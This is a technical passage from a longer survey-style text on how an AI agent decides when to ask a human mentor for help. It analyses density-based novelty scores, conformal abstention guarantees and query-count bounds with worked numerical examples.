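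A single Gaussian fails the first condition even in a very simple case. Suppose the mentor has answered 500 inputs at $-3$ and 500 at $+3$. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 9, so its log density is $-2.52$ at the data and $-2.02$ at 0. Any threshold that accepts the data also accepts every point between the clusters, and the score is highest at 0, which is 3 units from the nearest answer. If $L=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the distance rule limits the loss from an error to 0.1, but an error at 0 could cause a loss of 0.6.

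It also fails the second condition. Suppose the agent asks about an input at 10. Refitting the Gaussian with this answer raises the log density at 10 only from $-7.57$ to $-7.51$. With a threshold of $-3$, the agent would still ask about an input at 10 after 1,000 answers at 10.

DDU's separate Gaussians solve the first problem only if each class forms a single cluster. If edible mushrooms come in a white form at $-3$ and a brown form at $+3$, the Gaussian for "edible" is densest between them, where a poisonous species of intermediate colour may lie.

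Even when a class really is Gaussian, the distance rule and a density threshold can give opposite results if there are many features. In 640 dimensions with variance 1 in each direction, nearly all samples lie about 25 units from the mean, so there is no data near the mean, where the density is highest. A typical new sample is more than 30 units from the nearest of 500 earlier ones. With $\varepsilon$ below 30, the distance rule would trigger a request for help on practically every new input, while a density threshold set on the training data would accept nearly all of them. Embeddings on a sphere have a similar problem. Text embeddings usually have length 1, according to *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), which studies a related model with independent inputs. Two random vectors of length 1 in 512 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, well over the $\varepsilon$ of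 0.97 in the table.

The score must also be specific to the action, but DDU sums the densities of all classes. A designer can fix this by using only the density for the proposed action, fitted to inputs for which the mentor recommended that action.

The density must be fitted only to answered states. A robot that refits its density to every place it has visited will soon treat its usual route as familiar, even if the mentor has never commented on that route. Training examples count as answered states if their labels are what the mentor would have said.

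A kernel density estimate with a bump on each answered state can meet both conditions. For one action with $N$ answers at $s_1,\dots,s_N$, define

$$q_a(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad \tau=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the width of the bumps. An average cannot reach $\tau$ unless at least one of its terms does, so $q_a(s)\ge\tau$ guarantees an answer within $\varepsilon$.

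Whether the agent eventually stops asking depends on the bump width $h$. With $h=\varepsilon/10$ and 10,000 answers, a single answer raises the score above the threshold everywhere within $0.90\varepsilon$ of it. With $h=\varepsilon/2$, the threshold is 0.135, and one answer among 10,000 contributes at most 0.0001. The agent would have to ask more than 1,500 times at a new point far from all the others before it could act alone there. With narrow bumps, the score behaves almost exactly like the distance to the nearest answer, so the theorem's guarantee carries over, but the agent also needs many queries in high dimensions.

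### Bi-Lipschitz features and feature collapse

If a network computes the features through a map $f$, local generalization has to hold for distances between features. Suppose it holds for distances between inputs with the constant $L$, and that $f$ is bi-Lipschitz, meaning it satisfies the two-sided inequality from the description of DDU with $K_L>0$. Two inputs whose features are within $\varepsilon$ of each other are then at most $\varepsilon/K_L$ apart, so local generalization holds for the features with the constant $L/K_L$. The upper constant $K_U$ limits how far apart the features can spread, and therefore the number of queries. Feature collapse is the case $K_L=0$. If safe ice and cracked ice have the same features but require different actions, the distance between their features is 0 but the loss is not, so no constant is large enough. Collapse does no harm when the same action is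 equally good for both inputs, and it can save queries.

A network can have the problem and still be accurate on familiar data. van Amersfoort and colleagues placed a Gaussian process on a network's features and tried to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. One version without the bi-Lipschitz constraint classified 93.6 percent of familiar images correctly, but its AUROC for separating the two datasets was 0.498, no better than chance. A version with the constraint reached 95.7 percent and 0.959. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

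An ordinary image network cannot fully satisfy the constraint. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz, and a Wide ResNet maps the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 640 features. They also describe how to find a collapse by starting at any image and taking many tiny steps, each in a direction that leaves the features almost unchanged. A thousand steps of length 0.01 in roughly the same direction move the image about 10 units but change the features by only about 0.1, ignoring constants, and smaller steps reduce that change further.

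Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to bi-Lipschitz features, but it supports only a weaker claim. Smith and colleagues show that a residual layer preserves differences in the coarse structure of images if its correction is a contraction and the difference between the images is mostly coarse. They could not prove that the second condition carries over from layer to layer. A hairline crack in the ice is a fine detail, so it could disappear from the features without contradicting their result.

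The inequality also depends on how one measures distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that choosing a suitable measure can be hard for high-dimensional data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a distance that is positive only between inputs with different meanings. Pixel distance does not satisfy this assumption, since moving the camera slightly changes many pixels while a crack changes few. Even a feature map that preserved pixel distances perfectly would leave the designer with a very large $L$.

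## Conformal abstention, for a promise about the average error rate

Distance-based methods guarantee almost nothing once a network has hundreds of features. Conformal prediction avoids this problem. It caps an average error rate without assuming anything about the features, the network, or how answers vary between similar inputs. It assumes only that new inputs are drawn in the same way as the examples in a calibration set, which have known answers and were not used to train the network.

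### Exchangeability and the rank argument

Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and flips it repeatedly. The flips are exchangeable because the order of heads and tails doesn't affect a sequence's probability, but they are dependent because a run of heads makes further heads more likely. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several models of independent draws usually makes the draws dependent but leaves them exchangeable. Calibration photographs taken in spring and new ones taken in autumn are not exchangeable. The inputs of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next are generally not exchangeable either.

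Suppose the mushroom agent estimates weights from photographs, and the mycologist weighs 19 mushrooms that weren't used in training. This gives 19 errors in grams. If a new mushroom is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, from smallest to largest. With probability 18/20, it is among the 18 smallest, which happens exactly when it is below the 18th smallest of the 19 known errors. If that 18th smallest error is 12 grams, the agent can report its estimate plus or minus 12 grams, and the interval will contain the true weight with probability 90 percent.

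This method is called split conformal prediction, and the interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the truth. For $n$ calibration examples and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error. Ties can only increase the coverage.

The designer can also use any other function that measures how badly an answer fits an input, provided it is fixed before calibration. The method then returns every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that coverage holds however poor the model or the score is, although a bad score can produce uselessly large sets. An agent could query whenever its set contains more than one answer, as some robots described in a later section do.

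### Choosing a threshold for abstention

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from coverage to any bounded loss that never increases as a rule gets stricter. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied it to agents that can decline to answer. The loss is 1 if the agent answers alone and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or asks for help. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into requests for help, so the loss cannot increase.

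Suppose a high score means confidence, as with a log density, and the agent answers alone when the score is above a threshold $\lambda$. The designer sets $\lambda$ as follows:

1. Train the network and fix the score.
2. Run the agent on $n$ calibration inputs and record each answer, its score, and whether it is wrong.
3. For each threshold, count the wrong answers $W(\lambda)$ that the agent would have given without asking.
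4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With $n=200$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the condition is $W+1\le 20.1$, so the agent may give at most 19 wrong answers on the calibration set. The threshold is therefore the 20th highest score among the wrong answers. The agent must answer only when its score is strictly higher than this, because answering at the threshold would allow a 20th wrong answer.

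The proof compares this threshold with one that the designer could choose only by knowing the new input's correct answer. Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest threshold that lets through at most 20 wrong answers among all 201 inputs, including the new one. Reordering the inputs does not change $\lambda'$. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the probability that its answer is wrong and gets through under $\lambda'$ is at most 20/201, or 9.95 percent. The real threshold lets through at most 19 wrong answers among the first 200 inputs, and therefore at most 20 among the 201, so it is at least as strict as $\lambda'$ and cannot increase this probability.

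A very small calibration set forces the agent to ask every time. Even with no wrong answers, the left-hand side of the condition is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration inputs.

The probability of 9.95 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a designer has only one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a bound for a single set of independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the long-run rate of wrong answers is at most

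$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 18.2 percent with 200 calibration inputs and 12.1 percent with 3,200.

The score must be fixed before calibration, which conflicts with the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues, where the agent updates its store after every query. If an agent refits its density to new answers, its score changes, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold and the designer needs new calibration data.

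### Validity with any score

Nothing in the proof depends on what the score means. A random number drawn for each input gives the same guarantee.

Suppose a model would be wrong on 300 of 1,000 inputs if it always answered. Of these inputs, 100 are novel, with the lowest densities, and the model is wrong on all of them. The other 900 are familiar, and the model is wrong on 200 of them because they are ambiguous, which has nothing to do with their density. The target is $\alpha=0.1$. Ignoring sampling error, the rule gives these results:

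| Score | Answers given | Wrong answers | Queries | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking of errors | 800 | 100 | 200 | 12.5% |
| Density | 450 | 100 | 550 | 22.2% |
| Random number | 333 | 100 | 667 | 30% |
| Density with its sign reversed | 100 | 100 | 900 | 100% |

The promise holds with all four scores, since the agent answers alone and wrongly on 10 percent of inputs. With a random score, the agent has to ask about two thirds of the time. For this promise, a better score only reduces how often the agent has to ask.

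The last row could come from a simple mistake like the reversed comparison in the DDU code listing. The agent asks for help with every familiar input and answers alone on every novel one. Every answer it gives is wrong, but calibration does not reveal the problem, because 100 wrong answers in 1,000 inputs is the error rate the designer allowed.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

An agent that asks for help has at least three rates that someone might call its error rate:

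- The joint error rate is the probability that the agent answers alone and is wrong, out of all inputs. Conformal risk control caps it.
- The selective error rate is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the agent answered alone.
- The false-alarm rate is the probability that a novelty test flags an input from the familiar distribution.

A patient who receives an answer from a medical agent presumably cares about the selective error rate. In the table, that rate ranges from 12.5 to 100 percent, although the joint rate is always 10 percent. The selective rate is the joint rate divided by the share of inputs answered, so the gap between the two is largest for agents that ask often.

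### The 2024 experiments on language models

The same gap appears in the results of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. They tested the method on Gemini Pro, a Google language model from 2023, using TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences. TriviaQA questions have short factual answers, while Temporal Sequences questions are about when a person could have gone somewhere and often lead to long answers.

For each question, they took the model's most likely response and sampled ten more. The match count is the number of samples that the model itself judged to agree with the most likely response. The expected match count is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each. They compared both with the log-probability of the most likely response. The table shows averages over ten random calibration sets, each with 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences.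 The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Questions and target | Score | Abstained | Answered and wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | – |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
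| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

All the joint rates are below target. But on TriviaQA with the expected match count, about one answer in five is wrong. The plain match count fails there because it takes only eleven values. Even when all ten samples agreed, the model was wrong too often, and the only stricter option was to never answer. A log density is continuous, so it rarely produces ties.

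The correction for the new input mattered most when the calibration set was small. With 20 TriviaQA questions for calibration and log-probability as the score, the joint rate was 14.0 percent when the threshold was chosen without the correction and 4.3 percent with it.

The guarantee also depends on how answers are judged to be wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared answers with the reference answers automatically and checked 100 of these comparisons by hand for each dataset. On Temporal Sequences, a standard measure of word overlap was wrong in 45 of the 100 cases, while the model was wrong in 4 when asked to compare the answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same issue for models that write database queries, where the reported risk depends on the labels used for calibration.

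### Controlling the selective error rate

Much of the newer work tries to control the selective error rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that this rate is more useful than the joint rate because anyone can see whether the agent answered. The selective rate is also harder to control. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that it is a ratio, and that moving the threshold changes both the number of wrong answers and the number of answers.

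A stricter threshold can therefore make the selective error rate worse. Suppose the 100 densest of 1,000 mushroom photographs are dark ones in which the two species look the same, and the agent is wrong on 50 of them. It is wrong on 20 of the next 600 and on 200 of the 300 sparsest. Its error rate is 27 percent if it always answers, 10 percent if it answers only on the 700 densest, and 50 percent if it answers only on the 100 densest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a condition, rank-calibration, that rules this out by requiring inputs just below any threshold to have at least as high an average loss as those above it. There is no particular reason to expect a density score to meet this condition, because density does not measure ambiguity.

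Plain conformal risk control is not valid here. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) construct losses that can rise as the rule gets stricter, and show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. There are several ways to fix this.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a grid of $K$ thresholds in advance. For each one, they compute an upper confidence limit on the selective error rate that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. They then choose the least strict threshold whose limit is at most $\alpha$, or report that the target is unattainable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the limits hold at once, so the chosen threshold's error rate is at most $\alpha$. With 20 thresholds, $\delta=0.05$, a target of 10 percent and an exact binomial limit,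 a threshold at which the agent answers 200 calibration inputs qualifies only if at most 8 of those answers are wrong. Implementers should follow the theorem rather than the paper's pseudocode, which tries every calibration score as a threshold without dividing $\delta$. The proof also requires independent examples, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests thresholds from the strictest downwards and stops at the first failure, which avoids dividing $\delta$. With the mushroom photographs above, this scan would fail on the dark ones and certify no threshold, even for a target of 20 percent. A fixed grid that included the threshold for the 700 densest photographs could certify that one.

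Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps the simple rule and measures how much the risk changes when one example leaves the calibration set. If the risk hardly changes, the rule needs only a small correction. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90 percent among answered inputs, the estimated correction was 0.006, and the uncorrected rule ended up just below 90 percent. This estimate comes from resampling the calibration data and has no guarantee of its own. A bound on the selective error rate also requires dividing the correction by the share of inputs answered, a factor the stated bound omits. For an agent that answers a fifth of its inputs, this raises the correction from 0.006 to 0.03.

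*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, for general bounded losses, the excess over the target is on the order of $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$ for a grid of $m$ thresholds and $n$ examples. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.07, ignoring constants.

### When the target is out of reach

A random score no longer works for the selective error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 30 percent of inputs and answers only when a random number exceeds a threshold. Then 30 percent of its answers are wrong at every threshold, so it can meet a 10 percent target only by never answering.

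Even a perfect score has a price. Kotte shows that if the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of inputs, any rule that meets the target $\alpha$ must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. For $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this is 22 percent. The agent gives all 700 correct answers in 1,000 and can afford 78 wrong ones, since 78 is about 10 percent of 778. Density does much worse in the earlier example. The familiar inputs have an error rate of 22 percent at every density, so no density threshold can meet a 10 percent target. To promise a low selective error rate, a designer needs a score that also detects ambiguity.

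In Kotte's experiments with six language models, his most sensitive test certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80 percent of the time on average, so even with a perfect score they would have had to abstain on 78 percent of questions to reach a 10 percent error rate on the rest.

Xu and colleagues tried to improve the score with signals from inside the network. They measure how much the layers thought to store facts change the direction of the model's internal vectors, on the theory that a large change indicates relevant knowledge. Across six datasets, an average of 75 percent of the answers given were correct. Their formal bound uses the share of correct answers in the calibration set as the model's exact accuracy. If 70 of 100 calibration answers are correct, that estimate has a standard error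 of almost five percentage points, which the bound doesn't account for.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) selects which inputs to accept, then controls the risk of their prediction sets. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops exchangeability and allows an adversary to choose the feedback. A later section covers methods for inputs that change.

### A conformal p-value on density

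A designer can also apply the rank argument directly to the density score, without any labels. Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be the log densities of the calibration inputs and $q$ that of the new input. Its conformal p-value, in the form that *ConfHit* (2026) gives, is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: q_i\le q\}}{n+1}.$$

If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the probability that $p$ is at most 0.05 is no more than 5 percent. With 200 calibration inputs, the agent queries when at most 9 of them have a density no higher than the new input's, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10/201, or 4.98 percent. Among 10,000 familiar inputs, the expected number of unnecessary queries is at most about 498.

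The calibration inputs must be separate from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues set their threshold at the 1st percentile of training densities, but the network and its Gaussians were fitted to those same examples. New inputs of a familiar kind may have lower densities, in which case more than 1 percent of them will trigger a query.

The p-value, like the density itself, does not depend on which answers are right, so it controls neither the joint nor the selective error rate. It also does not limit how many novel inputs the test misses.

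Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, that the p-values of different inputs depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts them all. With 200 independent calibration inputs and a continuous score, the false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Bates and colleagues offer an adjusted p-value that is valid for the designer's particular calibration set.

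### Why no guarantee covers each individual input

An agent can keep its average error rate within the promised limit and still be wrong every time for one group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals that contain the true value for 95 percent of patients overall could miss it for every patient under 25, as long as they contain it often enough for older patients.

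Without further assumptions, no method can give useful intervals with 95 percent coverage for every individual patient when the features are continuous. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that any method with this coverage must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

A similar argument applies to abstention. Suppose an agent must guarantee that, at every input and for every possible distribution, the probability of answering alone and being wrong is at most 10 percent. Take an input $x$ where it would answer alone for half of all possible calibration sets. Now change the distribution only in a tiny region around $x$, so that the agent's answer there is wrong. If the region contains a billionth of all inputs, 200 calibration examples will almost certainly miss it. The agent will then still answer alone at $x$ about half the time and be wrong, which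 violates the guarantee. To meet the guarantee, it could answer alone at most 10 percent of the time at almost every input, however accurate it was.

Local generalization would rule out the second world if the change in the right answer made a large difference to the payoff. Conformal methods do not assume local generalization, so they cannot use a correct answer at one input as evidence about nearby inputs.

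### Guarantees for groups

A weaker goal is to protect every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs ($\delta$ is not a failure probability here). One simple way is to reduce the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$. For a 5 percent error rate in every group that contains at least a tenth of the inputs, the overall rate must be at most 0.5 percent, because all the errors might fall in one group. An abstaining agent would then need at least 199 calibration examples before it could answer anything. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, essentially no method can do better if it has to protect all groups of that size.

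It is less demanding to name a few groups in advance and calibrate a threshold for each. For a density score, bands of density are a natural choice. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the sparsest tenth contained all the novel inputs, and the model was wrong on every one. With a single threshold and a random score, the agent would answer a third of them, so its joint error rate in that band would be 33 percent. If the designer instead calibrates separate thresholds on 200 examples, about 20 of those examples fall in the sparsest band. The condition $(W+1)/21\le0.1$ then allows one wrong answer among them, and the agent's joint error rate in the band is at most 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

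Each group needs its own calibration examples. At a target of 10 percent, the agent always asks for help on a group with fewer than 9 of them. A group that makes up 1 percent of inputs therefore needs a calibration set of about 900, and more if the agent is to answer often. Angelopoulos finds a similar difficulty with small groups for a related guarantee, that predictions are unbiased in each of several overlapping groups. The bias this guarantee permits grows in inverse proportion to the group's share of the data.

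Separate thresholds protect only the groups the designer has defined, and only on average within each. If a third species of mushroom has features close to those of the edible one, its photographs fall in a dense band. If the species is rare, the agent can misclassify every photograph of it while the band's average error rate stays within its limit. And if the species appears only after deployment, the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so even the average guarantee fails.

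## Checking that the score falls as the agent learns

A conformal threshold caps the average error rate but lets the agent ask forever. KWIK learners, the Bayesian imitator and the distance rule have bounds on the number of queries because each answer uses up part of a limited supply of uncertainty. A signal without this property cannot have such a bound. For example, if the same photograph arrives every day and the mentor's answers never bring the signal for it below the threshold, the agent asks about it every day.

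*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) states a weaker principle, that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should never increase as training samples are added. A signal that stays constant above the threshold satisfies this principle, but a query bound requires the signal to end up below the threshold and stay there wherever the mentor has answered often enough.

### Doubling the data leaves a Gaussian unchanged

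Suppose the mycologist labels a second batch of photographs with exactly the same features and labels as the first. The mean of each class is an average, its covariance is an average of squared deviations, and its share of the data is a ratio. Doubling every count changes none of these, so the DDU score of every input stays the same. It would also stay the same with a thousand copies of the data. (Software that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ produces a tiny difference.)

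A density can fall even where the agent has forgotten nothing, because total probability is always 1. If the mycologist adds a third species with as many photographs as the first two together, the first two species' shares of the total probability halve. The log density of a typical edible mushroom drops by $\ln 2$, from −2.52 to −3.21, and the agent may start asking about it again.

Recomputing the threshold after every refit does not help either. A threshold at the 1st percentile of the training densities always flags about 1 percent of familiar inputs, however much the agent has learned. The agent therefore makes about 10,000 queries per million familiar inputs, and the total grows without limit.

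### A width that shrinks with each answer

Linear regression provides a signal with a similar formula that does carry a guarantee. Suppose each input has a vector $\varphi$ of $d$ fixed features, and the correct answer is $\varphi\cdot\theta^*$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. The agent keeps a matrix $V$ built from the inputs that the mentor has answered and computes the elliptical width $w$ of each new input:

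$$V=\lambda I+\sum_i \varphi_i\varphi_i^\top,\qquad w(\varphi)=\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi .$$

The designer sets $\lambda>0$, which makes $V$ invertible even before the first answer. The Mahalanobis distance also inverts a matrix, but that matrix is an average over the data, while $V$ is a sum. More answers therefore make $V$ larger and the width smaller, even if they repeat earlier ones.

With a single feature $\varphi=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the width after $n$ answers is $1/(1+n)$. An agent that asks when the width is above 0.1 asks nine times about this input and then stops. In general, one more answer at an input of width $w$ reduces its width to $w/(1+w)$. An answer never increases the width of other inputs, but it may leave it unchanged. After nine answers at $(1,0)$, that input has width 0.1, while $(0,1)$ still has width 1 because the answers contain no information about the second weight.

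*The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) explains the shrinkage through the eigenvalues of $V$, which measure how much data the agent has in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. An input has a large width only if it points partly in a direction with a small eigenvalue, and the mentor's answer to that input then increases the eigenvalue.

### Counting the queries

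Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, the agent asks exactly when the width is above a threshold $\tau\le 1$, and $V$ includes only answered inputs. The limit on the number of queries $N$ follows in four steps:

1. Each query at width $w$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by exactly $1+w$. The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$, so after $N$ queries it is $\lambda^d\prod_i(1+w_i)$.
2. The eigenvalues of $V$ add up to at most $d\lambda+N$. The determinant is their product, which is largest when they are all equal, so it is at most $(\lambda+N/d)^d$.
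3. Taking logarithms gives $\sum_i\ln(1+w_i)\le d\ln\!\big(1+N/(d\lambda)\big)$.
4. Since $\min\{1,w\}\le 2\ln(1+w)$ and every query has a width above $\tau$,

$$N\tau\;\le\;2d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{N}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a short proof of the determinant argument, known as the elliptical potential lemma. The second step comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári.

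The left side grows linearly with $N$ and the right side only logarithmically, so $N$ is bounded. For $d=10$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the agent asks at most 902 times, however long the run lasts. Skipping the approximation in step 4 and using $N\ln(1+\tau)$ on the left lowers the limit to 385.

With 512 features, the simpler formula gives about 46,200 queries, while the distance rule needed 987,000 random queries in a million rounds. The improvement comes from assuming linearity, which lets an answer in one place determine answers far away.

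The condition $\tau\le1$ matters only if $\lambda$ is below 1, since no width can exceed $1/\lambda$. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that the number of rounds with widths above 1 is at most on the order of $d\log(1+1/\lambda)$, again regardless of the length of the run.

### From small width to small error

The query limit does not depend on the mentor's answers, so it holds even if the linear model is completely wrong. Suppose the features have collapsed so that every photograph has the single feature 1. With $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the agent asks nine times and then gives the same answer forever, which is wrong half the time if half the mushrooms are poisonous.

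Turning a small width into a small error requires assumptions about the answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári assume that the target is linear in the features, that $\theta^*$ has length at most $S$, and that the noise in each answer has mean zero given everything before it and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. They estimate the weights by least squares with a penalty of $\lambda$ on their squared length. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the estimate $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

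$$\big|\varphi\cdot\hat\theta-\varphi\cdot\theta^*\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{w(\varphi)}\left(R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det V/\lambda^d}}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S\right)$$

for all inputs and at all times. The first term in the bracket comes from noise, and the second from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

With $R=0.1$, $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula guarantees only that the agent that makes at most 902 queries answers within 0.54 of the truth, although the correct answers all lie between −1 and 1. A threshold of $\tau=0.0025$ is enough for a tolerance of 0.1, but it raises the query limit to about 71,000. This is a full KWIK guarantee for linear targets.

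*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012) presents a KWIK learner for the same problem that uses the length of $V^{-1}\varphi$ as its signal, with $\lambda=1$. The counting argument uses the trace of $V^{-1}$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at $d$, stays positive, and falls by at least $\alpha^2/2$ with each query whose signal is above $\alpha$, so the agent asks fewer than $2d/\alpha^2$ times, which is 2,000 for $d=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's KWIK bound grows as $d/\varepsilon^4$, compared with the $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ that Li and colleagues reported.

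Walsh and colleagues' proof of accuracy has a gap. An adversary can choose later inputs in response to the noise in earlier answers, which makes the inputs and the noise dependent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Walsh and colleagues among several authors who overlooked this dependence, and give a bound that handles it. The gap does not affect the count of queries, which uses only the inputs.

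### What breaks when the features change

The counting argument only works if the feature map stays fixed throughout the run. Suppose the mentor has answered 99 times about an input with features $(1,0)$. With $\lambda=1$, the input's width is 0.01. If retraining moves this input to $(0,1)$ but the agent keeps the old matrix, the width rises to 1 and the agent starts asking about a familiar input. An input the mentor has never answered about may also move to $(1,0)$ and get a width of 0.01, which is the more dangerous mistake.

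A designer can avoid this by storing the answered inputs and rebuilding $V$ with their new features. An input that the mentor has answered $n$ times then has a width of at most $1/(\lambda+n)$ under any feature map with vectors of length at most 1. But similar inputs that used to share a direction may now point in different directions, so their widths can rise, and the determinant can fall back towards its starting value. The query count then has to start again. With $K$ feature maps in a run, the argument gives

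$$N\tau\le 2dK\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{N}{d\lambda}\Big),$$

so an agent that keeps retraining has no fixed limit.

Retraining also invalidates the error bound. The bound requires an input's features to be fixed before the noise in its answer occurs, but training the network on that answer makes its features depend on the noise. A designer who wants both guarantees can freeze the feature map and update only the last layer and $V$. The linearity assumption then has to hold for the frozen features.

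### Eluder dimension and other function classes

The eluder dimension extends this kind of count to functions that are not linear. Take a class of functions $F$ with the truth $f^*$ in it, and a scale $\beta$. Consider sequences of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ in which, for every $i$, some function $f_i$ in the class satisfies

$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\beta\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\beta^2 .$$

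The agent can still be wrong on each input in such a sequence, because a function that nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs is wrong on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence at scale $\beta$ or any larger scale. For linear functions of $d$ features with bounded weights, it is on the order of $d$. For the lock with 20 switches, it is 1,048,575, the same as the worst-case number of queries under KWIK.

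*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to bound the number of queries to a noisy mentor. The agent keeps a regression estimate of the probability that the mentor would choose each action. It then finds $\Delta$, the most those probabilities could change at the current input if the estimate were replaced by another function in the class that stays close to the agent's predictions at the queried inputs. When the functions output probabilities directly, the agent asks if the gap between its two most likely actions is at most $2\Delta$. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2, so the agent acts alone if $\Delta=0.05$ and asks if $\Delta=0.15$. Even when $\Delta$ is large, the agent does not ask if the uncertainty is too small to change its decision.

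Their query bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$N\;\lesssim\;T_\epsilon+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}\cdot\mathfrak E}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\mathfrak E$ is the eluder dimension, $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the regret of the regression method, and $T_\epsilon$ counts the inputs on which the mentor's own two most likely actions are within $\epsilon$ of each other. For ten linear features and a million inputs, $\mathrm{Reg}$ is about $10\ln 10^6=138$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the second term is about 34,500. If the mentor is nearly undecided on 2 percent of the inputs, $T_\epsilon$ adds another 20,000.

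For imitation learning, where each episode has $H$ steps and the agent's actions affect what it sees next, the bound becomes

$$N\;\lesssim\;H\sum_{h=1}^{H}T_{\epsilon,h}+\frac{H}{\epsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Reg}_h\,\mathfrak E_h .$$

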